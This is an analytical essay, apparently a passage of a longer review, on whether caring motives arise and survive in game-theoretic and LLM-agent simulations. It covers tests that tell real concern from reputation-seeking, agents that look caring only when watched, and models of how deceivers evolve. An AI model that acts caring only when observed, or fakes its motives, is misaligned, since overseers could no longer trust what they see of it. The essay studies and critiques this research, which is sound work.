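- If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3 and refusing is worth 5(1 − λ), so the agent should cooperate when λ is above 0.4.
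- If the partner refuses, cooperating is worth 5λ and refusing is worth (1 − λ) + λ = 1, so the agent should cooperate when λ is above 0.2.

When λ multiplies only the partner's payoff and the agent's own payoff counts in full, the threshold is about 0.67 for helping a cooperator and 0.25 for helping a refuser. Helping a refuser takes less concern because the agent loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, while in helping a cooperator the agent loses 2 points and the partner gains 3. An agent with a λ of 0.3 that knew its partner's move would therefore help refusers and exploit cooperators, which is the opposite of tit-for-tat.

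When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in the following percentages of rounds:

| λ of both agents | Without learning about the partner | With learning about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Cooperation therefore rose near the single-round threshold of 0.4, and it rose gradually because the agents' choices were partly random. At the threshold an agent cooperates half the time, so two independent agents both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds. For both to cooperate in half the rounds, each must cooperate about 71 per cent of the time. For agents that didn't learn about their partners, Albarracin and colleagues calculated that cooperating and refusing would be equally attractive at 0.42 and that cooperation would rise fastest at 0.451.

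They then compared three types of agent. Purely selfish pairs never cooperated, and neither did pairs that learned about their partners but had a λ of zero. When pairs learned in the same way but had a λ of 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. This clearly shows that prediction and concern are separate parts of an agent, but the result was almost inevitable because the agents considered only the current round.

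Looking further ahead greatly increased cooperation when the partner reciprocated. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it considered one round and 95 per cent when it considered two. Its concern for its partner hadn't changed, but it could now predict that cooperating would bring cooperation in return. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may have some of the same effect as λ in their model. They also set λ by hand, so their experiment can't show whether modelling others would ever raise it.

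Concern hurt an agent when its partner had none. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and scored 4.99 points a round less than that partner, out of a maximum gap of 5. In a separate test against a player that never cooperated, it predicted the refusals almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, because nothing it learned could change its λ. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this by lowering its regard for partners that seem selfish.

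The results are less reliable where one partner's λ stayed fixed and the other's varied. With the partner at 0.7, the agent at 0.2 and no learning about the partner, mutual cooperation occurs in 49 per cent of rounds in one analysis and 1.8 per cent in another. The lower figure is more plausible, because a partner with that much concern nearly always cooperates, and an agent with λ below 0.4 is better off exploiting it.

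### People who understand but do not care

Humans can also understand others without caring about them. People with psychopathy often have largely intact cognitive empathy but reduced affective empathy. Byrnes imagines that seeing a friend get punched might briefly remind a sociopath of being punched himself, but he would realise that he was in no danger and carry on with his day.

Psychopathy shows that someone can be skilled at reading people without feeling concern for them, but simulation may still contribute to concern in people without psychopathy. Millidge points out that people with psychopathy usually have other problems, including blunted emotions, reckless behaviour and difficulty learning from punishment. He speculates that their reward models are abnormal, so that feelings about their own experiences don't extend to other people's in the usual way. If he is right, somebody who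 learns normally from rewards and punishments should not lack concern. Byrnes's account allows for somebody who learns normally but lacks concern because they are missing a social drive. Measuring both learning and concern in the same people could help to decide between the two accounts.

Albarracin and colleagues draw only a "coarse formal analogy" between psychopathy and an agent that models others well but has a low λ. Such an agent is selfish, but it doesn't have the blunted emotions or trouble learning associated with psychopathy.

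### Recognising other agents through oneself

If an agent stays indifferent to others when it models them separately from itself, perhaps it should use itself as the model for them. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) propose an agent that finds other agents by checking which parts of its surroundings behave as it might if it had different goals. The agent could then combine those agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions) with its own. They write that such a system would have "the propensity to care for other agents".

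They tested only the first part of this plan, on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. They trained one agent to collect food and another, the expert, to reach the lower-left edge. A third system started with a copy of the food collector's networks and watched the expert and a decoy that wandered at random. Nobody told the system which of the two was an agent. It then had to reach the edge itself. After 35 episodes, it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the expert, which suggests that it had picked out the expert's behaviour and ignored the decoy's.

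This is a neat demonstration of learning by observation, but it does not test whether the system cares. Kuhn and colleagues describe the task as "purely epistemic", meaning that the system only had to find out what was an agent and what that agent was trying to do. They have not yet built the joint policy, and whether the system cares depends on how that policy combines the other agent's goals with the system's own. If the policy gives the other agent's goals no weight, the system will understand the other agent but ignore its interests, and a negative weight would make the system spiteful.

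Taking on another agent's goal can also differ from wanting that agent to achieve it. The system learned to go to the edge itself, and nothing in the experiment rewarded it for helping the expert get there. A reader of Millidge's post raised the same problem, using chocolate as an example. Someone who absorbs your love of chocolate may want to eat it themselves rather than want you to have some. If there is only one bar, the two of you will then compete for it.

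The experiment also doesn't show how much the system gained by modelling others through itself, because Kuhn and colleagues compared it with a random walk and with the expert, but not with an identical system that started from random networks. They acknowledge that the world was small and fully visible, and that they chose a starting agent similar to the one it had to imitate.

### Tests that tell concern from calculation

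Byrnes says that self-interested kindness ends when the situation changes, so the basic test is to remove every reward for helping. Suppose an agent finds a trapped stranger it will never meet again, and nobody else is watching. If the agent frees the stranger, the agent loses 1 point and the stranger gains 3. A caring agent will help if its λ is above one third, and a selfish agent won't. The stranger should be unrelated to the agent and have shown no sign of selfishness, because an agent with real but selective concern, such as the Bayesian Reciprocator, might otherwise fail the test.

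A selfish agent may help if it thinks somebody could be watching. If a good reputation would bring it ten rounds of cooperation worth 2 points each, even a 5 per cent chance of being seen justifies giving up 1 point to help. The experimenter can make this less likely by multiplying both the helper's loss and the recipient's gain by ten. A caring agent still needs a λ of one third, because the recipient gains 30 points for the 10 it gives up. The selfish agent now needs a 50 per cent chance of being seen, because the reputation is still worth only 20 points.

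Habit is harder to rule out, since an agent whose help others have always returned may free the stranger automatically. To test for this, the experimenter can change which action helps the stranger, so that the familiar one no longer works and an unfamiliar one does. An agent that cares about the stranger should switch once it understands the change, while an agent acting from habit will carry on as before. Repeating the test many times also helps, because a habit that is never rewarded should fade. But a reinforcement learner rewarded only with its own points will eventually unlearn any help that loses it points, whatever its original motive, so the experimenter should record the first few trials separately or stop the agent from learning during the test.

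An agent might also help only to end its own discomfort. To check for this, the experimenter can let the agent give up half a point to go where it can no longer see or hear the stranger. If distress is all that moves it, it will leave rather than give up more points to help. Another version lets the agent choose whether to find out that somebody needs help. One reader of Millidge's post expected to feel disgust and pity at the sight of hamburger meat being made, but liked hamburgers and so avoided thinking about it. Agents that help when they see suffering but avoid seeing it have less concern than their helping suggests.

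The experimenter can learn more from these tests by varying the stranger's benefit and finding the smallest one for which the agent will give up 1 point. Suppose an agent gives up the point for any benefit above 1.5 points when others are watching, but only for benefits above 5 when it is alone. It behaves as though λ were about 0.67 in public and 0.2 in private. The private figure is the better estimate of its concern, and the difference is probably due to calculation.

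The agent's reward model can provide earlier clues. Millidge suggests showing an agent test situations during training and measuring how its reward model rates what happens to others. Rating a stranger's injury as bad would be a promising sign, but the agent still has to act on that rating when doing so sets back its own interests.

A refusal to help is also ambiguous, because it can come from indifference or spite. When Albarracin and colleagues gave both agents a negative weight on the partner's payoff, both refused in every round, but purely selfish pairs also both refused in 99.9 per cent of rounds. The experimenter can tell these motives apart by letting the agent give up 1 point to take 3 away from the stranger, which only a sufficiently spiteful agent will do.

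## Finding out whether a caring motive survives competition

An experimenter who finds a positive λ in some agents knows only that the caring motive exists now. It will last only if the agents that have it leave at least as many copies of themselves as their selfish neighbours do.

### How a motive can pay for itself

Economists long took preferences as given (Alger, 2022, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*). In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari instead modelled preferences as evolving, using what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents do whatever best satisfies their preferences, their behaviour earns points, and the points determine which preferences spread. Güth and Yaari studied a simple game in which both players knew each other's preferences, and found that a taste for reciprocity was stable.

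An agent that wants something other than points can end up with more points than one that wants nothing else. Frank (1987) explained why in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush can expose a lie, but a person who reliably blushes when lying has a great advantage wherever others need to trust them. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a manager for a distant branch that she can never inspect. A selfish applicant can't convincingly promise to be honest, because he would gain by stealing once he had the job. She therefore gives the job and its salary to an applicant whose conscience shows in his face.

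Caring can also benefit an agent by changing what a selfish partner does. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) concluded that this depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. One agent's extra effort makes it worthwhile for the other to do more if the actions are complements, and less if they are substitutes.

Suppose two agents hunt together, and each scores its own effort × (10 + its partner's effort − its own effort). Two others fish in the same small pond, and each scores its own effort × (30 − its partner's effort − its own effort). Each agent knows its partner's λ and chooses its own best effort.

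| | Hunting (complements) | Fishing (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Each works 10 and scores 100 | Each works 10 and scores 100 |
| A carer with λ = 0.5 | Works 14 and scores 112 | Works 6 and scores 72 |
| The carer's selfish partner | Works 12 and scores 144 | Works 12 and scores 144 |

The caring hunter scores less than its partner but more than the 100 points that selfish hunters each get when they meet. While carers are rare, selfish hunters mostly meet each other, so the carers spread. In the pond, the carer holds back to leave more fish, but its partner takes them, so the carer loses.

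The caring hunter gains only because its partner knows that it cares. If the partner expects a selfish hunter, it works only 10. The caring hunter then works 12.5 and scores 93.75, less than it would score by being selfish. More generally, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if agents meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in points. This means that neither player could score more by changing only its own choice. In a single round of the donation game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to refuse.

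### Hidden motives and sorted partners

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept motives hidden but let agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Their index of assortativity, σ (sigma), is the probability that a member of a new type meets another member when the type is very rare. It is zero under random matching and one half between siblings who each take their values from a randomly chosen parent.

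The stable motive was a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality, with the weight on morality equal to σ. The selfish part is the agent's actual score, and the moral part is the score it would get if its partner acted as it does. In the donation game, donating lowers the selfish part by 1 point but raises the moral part by 2, because both players would donate. An agent with a moral weight of κ (kappa) therefore donates if 2κ > 1 − κ, or κ > 1/3, which is the same threshold as in Hamilton's rule.

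Alger and Weibull illustrate σ with a class of 100 business students. A teacher changes the business ethics of 40 of them, and graduates choose a classmate as their business partner half the time, which gives a σ of about 0.2. In a donation game, graduates with the stable motive would then help only when the benefit was more than five times the cost.

This morality can differ sharply from caring. Suppose two people meet at a narrow door. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If both do the same thing, neither gets any. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody insists on going first. A selfish visitor waits, because 1 point is better than none, and so does an altruist. A fully moral visitor tosses a coin, because that would work best if everyone did it, and so half the time neither person gets any points. Alger and Weibull, who credit the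 example to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, point out that the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor. An experimenter who finds stable helping among sorted agents therefore still has to check whether the agents respond to their partners' welfare.

The sorting also limits who benefits. In Alger and Weibull's simplest model, where new values arise within a single group, agents that can tell which group another agent belongs to end up with some morality towards their own group and none towards other groups.

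### How well carers must recognise one another

In Alger and Weibull's model, agents cannot choose their partners or imitate another type. If agents can see even an unreliable sign of each other's motives, caring agents may survive without being paired with each other more often than by chance.

Suppose carers make up a share p of a large population, and agents meet at random to play one round of the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1. A carer helps any partner it judges to be a carer, and its judgement is right with probability q. Selfish agents never help.

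- A carer meets another carer with probability p. Each helps the other with probability q, so the carer expects 3q − q = 2q points.
- It meets a selfish agent with probability 1 − p. It helps by mistake with probability 1 − q and loses 1 point.
- A selfish agent gets 3 points when it meets a carer that misjudges it, which happens with probability p(1 − q).

Carers therefore do better when:

2qp − (1 − p)(1 − q) > 3p(1 − q)

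This simplifies to 2qp > (1 − q)(1 + 2p), or q > (1 + 2p)/(1 + 4p).

| Share of carers | Accuracy they need |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.98 |

So caring is an advantage where others can recognise it, but it has trouble spreading when carers are rare. A rare carer meets so many selfish agents that even occasional mistakes cancel out what it gains from its few good partners. Raising the benefit b to 6 lowers the accuracy carers need from 0.86 to 0.75 when they make up a tenth of the population, but a single carer in a huge population would still need almost perfect accuracy.

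Some sorting makes it much easier for caring to get started. If rare carers judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, they do better than selfish agents once σ exceeds one ninth. If they only guess, with q = 0.5, σ must exceed one third, as in Hamilton's rule. Recognition and sorting can therefore partly replace each other. In practice, caring may begin among families or neighbours, and recognition may then let it spread among strangers.

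### Whether fakers drive out carers

So far q has been fixed. But selfish agents gain whenever a carer misjudges them, so selection should favour those that look caring. Suppose carers still recognise each other 90 per cent of the time, while selfish agents pass as carers with probability f and lose nothing by doing so. Carers then do better only if 1.8p > f(1 + 2p). If carers make up half the population, selfish agents do better once f exceeds 45 per cent.

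The arms race feared by ozb's reader would begin this way. The reader expected it to produce agents that were good at deception and extremely suspicious of everyone else. Ozb replied that real altruism is hard to fake, and planned to favour it with large rewards for cooperation. Ozb also planned to let predators, disease and harsh conditions limit the population so that agents would compete less for resources. The reader accepted that this might help but doubted it would be enough, because the agents might behave differently if they later moved to a world with more competition and smaller rewards for cooperation.

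McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, provide a way to test both positions. Their model has three types of agent. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators, honest defectors never help, and tactical deceivers never help but hide it, at a cost d. A cooperator helps a defector it has failed to avoid with probability s, and a deceiver's trick works with probability f. When deceivers are rare, they do better than cooperators if:

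b(1 − f)(1 − s) < c − d

The left side is what a deceiver loses when cooperators refuse to help it, and the right side is what it saves by deceiving instead of helping. With b = 3, c = 1, s = 0.1 and d = 0.2, deceivers spread if their deception works more than about 70 per cent of the time. Once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to deceive but still spend resources on deception. Honest defectors then take over, and cooperation collapses. An experimenter who looks only at the final population would find no deceivers and might miss what destroyed cooperation.

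Cooperators do better if they get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson modelled this by making f equal to the share of the population that does not deceive. With the same numbers, the population settles at about 59 per cent cooperators and 41 per cent deceivers. Each averages about 0.93 points a round, less than half of the 2 points they would get if everyone cooperated. So the reader was right that cooperation can produce deceivers, and ozb was right that cooperators can survive them. But their survival in this model depends on how quickly they are assumed to get better at detecting deception.

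The model also supports ozb's plan to make cooperation more rewarding. If b rises from 3 to 10, a fixed trick has to work about 91 per cent of the time for deceivers to spread. The model supports the reader's reply too, because deception becomes more attractive again if the rewards later fall.

The model also gives a precise meaning to the claim that real altruism is hard to fake. Even a trick that always works isn't worthwhile if it takes more effort than the help it replaces, so ozb's argument needs d to be greater than c. McNally and Jackson assume the opposite. Which assumption is right depends on the world the agents live in. An agent that only has to look generous for a moment can probably do so with little effort, while one that has to keep up the act for years in front of many witnesses may find it easier to help. McNally and Jackson also mention the biologist Robert Trivers's theory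 of self-deception, which says that people deceive others better when they believe their own story, because they show fewer signs of strain. Selection could therefore produce agents that sincerely think they care but stop helping when it takes more effort.

McNally and Jackson looked for the same pattern in 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps care for others' young. They then compared the scores with reports of tactical deception, allowing for brain size, evolutionary relatedness and how much researchers had studied each species. More cooperative species had more reports of deception, both in the wild and when the data included captive animals. Brain size made no significant difference. Most of the reports are anecdotes, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. McNally and Jackson call it initial support and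 not an authoritative test.

Animals can mislead each other without elaborate plans. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* describes how animals may appear more cooperative, or more badly treated, when others are watching. For example, low-ranking chimpanzees exaggerate their distress calls when a chimpanzee that outranks their attacker is nearby. An agent could learn such a habit by trial and error, so fakers may appear in a simulation before any agent has a theory of mind.

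### The price of being open to cooperation

Agents that can't tell whether a partner cares or is only pretending can still limit their losses. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can't cooperate without risking exploitation, because its partner might not cooperate in return. They measured an agent's safety by how far its expected score could fall, against any partner, below the score it could guarantee itself.

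They also found that the trade-off is mild in long games, because an agent can use what it gains to help more. Suppose two agents take turns in the donation game, and the first is willing to lose no more than 0.1 points on average. It starts by helping with probability 0.1. If its partner responds by helping with the same probability, the first agent gains 0.3 points on average and can then help with probability 0.3 without exceeding its limit. After another such exchange it can help with probability 0.9, and after that it can always help. If the partner stops responding, the first agent is no more than 0.1 points worse off on average than if it had never helped.

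Roman and colleagues turned this idea into a learning agent that adjusts its risk budget as it plays. They tested it in 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which two constant refusers would score 25 each and two constant cooperators 75 each. The average scores were:

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.01 | 25.00 |
| Learner trained to expect that cooperation will be returned | 55.21 | 9.89 |
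| Cautious learner with no initial budget | 34.12 | 24.82 |
| Cautious learner with a full initial budget | 45.35 | 24.64 |

Starting with a full budget lowered the cautious learner's score against the adversary by only 0.18 points and raised its score against a copy of itself by more than 11. The score against a copy was still far below the 75 points available, so the experiment supports the claim of a mild trade-off better than the claim of nearly full cooperation. The proof also assumes that the partner responds to the agent's willingness to cooperate, which real partners may be unable to see. The agent is protected only from falling well below its guaranteed score, so a partner could still take most of the gains from cooperation, as an extortioner does.

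This kind of caution barely helps an agent that cares about strangers. A recipient it meets only once can't return the help, so the helper can't rebuild its budget. Such a motive will survive selection only if the helper gains in some other way, for example because others recognise that it cares or because its help goes mostly to other carers.

### Putting the motive under selection

To find out whether caring survives, the experimenter can make λ heritable and let carers and selfish agents compete for the same places in the next generation. Agents also need some visible sign of λ. If the program displays each agent's true λ, selfish agents cannot fake caring, and the experimenter has decided the result in advance. It is better to let the sign and the motive mutate separately, so that selfish agents can evolve to look caring, and to record how often they succeed.

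An experiment can test the predictions from the recognition example. If carers judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, they should spread when they start above about 6 per cent of the population and usually die out when they start below that. If the experimenter scrambles the signs so that carers can only guess, they should lose at any starting share, as long as agents meet at random and newborns don't stay near their parents.

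A positive λ could still persist in the scrambled world without affecting behavior. When every benefit is three times the cost, an agent with a λ of 0.2 always refuses to help in a single round, as a selfish agent does, so selection can't remove the motive. The experimenter should therefore vary the benefit from one meeting to the next. If it is sometimes ten times the cost, the agent will help in those meetings while a selfish agent still refuses, and selection can act on that difference.

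## Judging results from simulated societies of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far are small networks or fixed rules that can do little more than move, pay or refuse. Researchers have also built societies out of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of human writing. The experimenter describes a situation in a prompt, the model replies with its action, and the simulation computes the result. These agents can bargain, threaten, form hunting parties and give reasons for what they do, so their worlds are the richest anyone has tried. Their results are also the easiest to over-interpret, because the models could already reason about people and cooperate before the simulation began.

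### A hunter-gatherer world made of text

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, put eight agents into a text-based prehistoric world. The agents can gather plants, hunt, give each other health points, send messages, rob, fight and reproduce. They die when their health points run out or when they reach the age limit. Plants are safe to collect. Animals provide more food but injure hunters who miss, and the agent that lands the last blow gets the whole reward and decides whether to share it. Newborns start with 3 health points out of a maximum of 40, so they usually need feeding.

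Each run started with two agents of each of four moral types, which the researchers wrote into the prompts:

- Universal agents help everyone and never rob or fight, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help universal agents and one another, and may fight the rest.
- Kin-focused agents help only their relatives, and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Selfish agents want as many offspring as possible but help nobody, including those offspring.

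The agents kept notes on everyone they dealt with, and before acting they checked that their plans fitted their moral type. Another model, GPT-5, correctly inferred the agents' types from their behaviour 89 per cent of the time. The agents therefore mostly behaved as their assigned types, but the prompts did not determine which type would survive.

In the baseline, food was plentiful, and agents talked for two rounds before each action and could see each other's types. Three other settings each changed one of these conditions. The table shows, for each type, how many runs ended with at least one member alive after 80 steps. Several types could survive the same run.

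| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | No survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All runs** | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The reported count of four baseline runs in which universal agents survived may be wrong, because the paper's labels for the individual runs show them surviving in only three.

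Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, that universal and reciprocal agents survive most reliably, and that selfish agents do badly everywhere. The totals support these conclusions, but the baseline supports them less well. In the baseline, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones, and families that helped only their own members survived most often. According to Zhou and colleagues, these families accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. Kin selection can explain this parochial cooperation without any concern for strangers.

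The samples are also small. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents survived in only one more run than universal agents. A type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive at least three out of four runs 31 per cent of the time. Kin-focused agents show the clearest contrast. They survived in six of the eight baseline runs but in none of the eight runs with scarce food or less talk. Luck matters a lot when each type has only two founders, because two bad hunts can wipe out the type. To measure the effect of luck, an experimenter could give all eight agents the same prompt, assign each of four meaningless labels to two agents, and count how often each label disappears.

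With so few runs, it is easy to find a convincing explanation for a pattern that isn't there. The study's project page, *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation* (2026), reports that reciprocal agents die out when types are hidden, because others mistake their retaliation for aggression. In the published results, they survived two of the four runs with hidden types. The paper also suggests that reciprocal agents were hurt by misjudging others, but they survived a smaller share of the runs with visible types (two of eight).

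### Why the selfish agents did badly

One of two explanations Zhou and colleagues offer for their results is that moral judgment takes time and can go wrong. To learn whom to trust, an agent has to spend part of a short life watching others, and it may still reject a good partner or be rejected by one. Universal agents avoid most of this by helping everyone, and because they never rob or fight, others seldom mistake them for enemies. This is consistent with their survival in all four runs with hidden types. It counts somewhat against the argument that modelling others leads to cooperation, because the agents that did best had the least need to judge one another. But universal agents may also have benefited from the reciprocal and kin-focused agents that fought selfish ones. Runs with only universal and selfish agents would show whether universal agents can survive without that protection.

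The other explanation is that selfish agents purge themselves, because they recognise each other as rivals and attack first, and nobody else wants to hunt with them. In the paper's most detailed example, from a run with scarce food, agents with wider moral concern did the purging instead. At the first step, a reciprocal agent named the two selfish agents as threats and told the others, "We should coordinate to eliminate them after we build up HP" (health points). A kin-focused agent killed one of them at step 10, and by step 15 the two allies had eliminated the other. Neither selfish agent had reproduced. The allies could plan this at the first step only because every agent's type was visible.

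It is also unclear why a selfish agent would kill its rivals. Under the rules, a fight between equals succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The attacker loses 1 health point per attempt, and the victim loses 6 if the attack succeeds. Killing a rival with 20 health points therefore takes about seven attempts, and every survivor benefits from the reduced competition. A robber also loses 1 point per attempt but gains 3 when it succeeds, for an average gain of 0.8 per attempt. A purely selfish agent should therefore rob its rivals and let others do the killing. The agents may have reasoned badly, or the model may have drawn on stories in which villains turn on each other.

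The selfish type was also handicapped because its offspring started life weak and got no help. An agent that wanted to spread its genes would feed its children, but Zhou and colleagues point out that such an agent would be hard to distinguish from the kin-focused type. The poor results of their selfish agents are therefore little evidence of how selfish agents that look after their young would do.

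The study's main limitation is that the researchers wrote and assigned the four moral types, and every child inherited its parent's type exactly. Without mutation, selection could act only on those four. The study can show which type lasts longest in a given world, but not that any of them would arise there.

Besides assigning types, the prompts also defined every agent's ultimate success as how common its family's genes were at the end. The note-taking form had every agent, including selfish ones, record whether the winner of a hunt had shared fairly and how to retaliate if not, so ideas of fairness and punishment were present from the start. The baseline result held up in two other models. Kin-focused agents dominated seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. But Zhou and colleagues tested the other three settings only with GPT-5-mini.

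### Generosity passed on as advice

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), did let strategies change between generations. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and were paired at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give away any part of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No pair met again, so the agents could not use direct reciprocity. A donor could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents then survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

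Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In sample strategies from the first and last generations, Claude's opening donation rose from 40 to 62 per cent of its resources, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 per cent. Cooperation did not develop in two of the five Claude runs, where the first generation gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold, but five runs are too few to locate one.

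When donors could also spend their own resources to take resources away from a partner, Claude's agents ended up richer and Gemini's poorer. This was because Gemini's agents punished their partners in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for Claude's.

All three models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to current ones. They remain useful because, under the same selection rules, cooperation rose with one model and fell with another. The difference must have come from the models, and may have come from how they rewrote advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this mutation bias, rather than selection, caused the trends.

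A small bias in how a model rewrites strategies can have a large effect on the population. Suppose the model turns a selfish strategy generous in 10 per cent of rewrites and a generous one selfish in 2 per cent. Without selection, the population will settle at about 83 per cent generous (10 ÷ 12).

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to check whether selection caused a change in agents' behaviour. They had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems for pay, and replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a neutral version, they randomly chose which agents to remove and whose prompts to copy and rewrite, and accuracy went from 38 to 67 per cent. This rise was not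 statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone could account for about half of the rise in the first market.

Another market charged agents for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote but did not fine them for wrong answers. The agents wrote less, and their accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because these models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Selection for brevity had made them less accurate, and selection for something else could likewise raise or lower cooperation as a side effect.

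Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents how the market paid them, so the agents could not plan around the rules. Vallinder and Hughes instructed their agents to maximise their resources and told them that the best half would survive. Those agents could therefore have worked out that a reputation for giving was useful, even without selection.

Later work has given such agents more ways to build reputations. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents play a repeated donation game in which recipients cannot repay donors but everyone can gossip. According to a summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read each other's messages before deciding whether to donate. However, these agents could already use gossip before the game began.

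### Models that reason before they act

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. In two studies of models from 2024 and early 2025, they mostly cooperated less than other language models. We would expect the opposite if careful thought about other agents led to cooperation.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4o in a public goods game, in which four players each keep their points or put them into a shared pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally, so each point a player contributes returns only half a point to them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in this game and in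 a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but it barely affected Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without it. The content of the reasoning probably matters more than the amount. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o generated for itself included a reminder to "ensure self-interest", which is an assumption about its goal rather than a conclusion drawn from the game.

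Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. Selection would therefore favour o1 within a mixed group but GPT-4o when whole groups compete.

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens (units of play money) in each of 15 rounds. The agents could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. In the human experiment the game was based on, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. Among the models without built-in reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 and the other three between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But o3-mini contributed more at higher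 reasoning settings, rising from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. So reasoning doesn't always make a model less cooperative, and these results may not hold for newer models.

### Cooperation learned from people

The main difficulty with all these experiments is that the models learned from human writing, which is full of fables about sharing, complaints about cheats and advice on keeping friends. Companies then usually train the models further to be helpful. When such agents share meat, they may be repeating habits that evolution and culture gave to humans, and the simulated world may have contributed nothing. Sharing that appears at the start of a simulation is therefore little evidence of that world's effects.

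Selection in these experiments changed which prompts or strategies were common, but not the underlying models, which kept the knowledge and habits they had learned from people.

Selfish behaviour may also come from training data. A reasoning model may have learned from textbooks to refuse to cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado did not tell their agents that the public goods game would be repeated, partly because the models might have learned in training that cooperation is the best strategy in repeated games. Vallinder and Hughes note that some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's.

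The source of the agents' cooperation matters a great deal to anyone who cites these societies as evidence that selection produces cooperation, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know how today's models will treat one another.

### Controls a judge should ask for

Anyone judging these results should first check whether the agents respond to the payoffs or to the wording. The experimenter can replace "donate" with "option Q" and "selfish" with "type 4" and see whether behaviour changes. A capable model may still recognise a famous game from its payoffs, so the experimenter should also vary those, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did with their Game Generator. A particularly useful test is to make each donated unit worth only half a unit to the recipient, so that giving makes the whole population poorer. Agents that keep giving at the same rate are probably following a habit.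 Vallinder and Hughes tried making each donated unit worth 1.5 or 3 units and found the same pattern as before, but at both values donations still increased the group's total.

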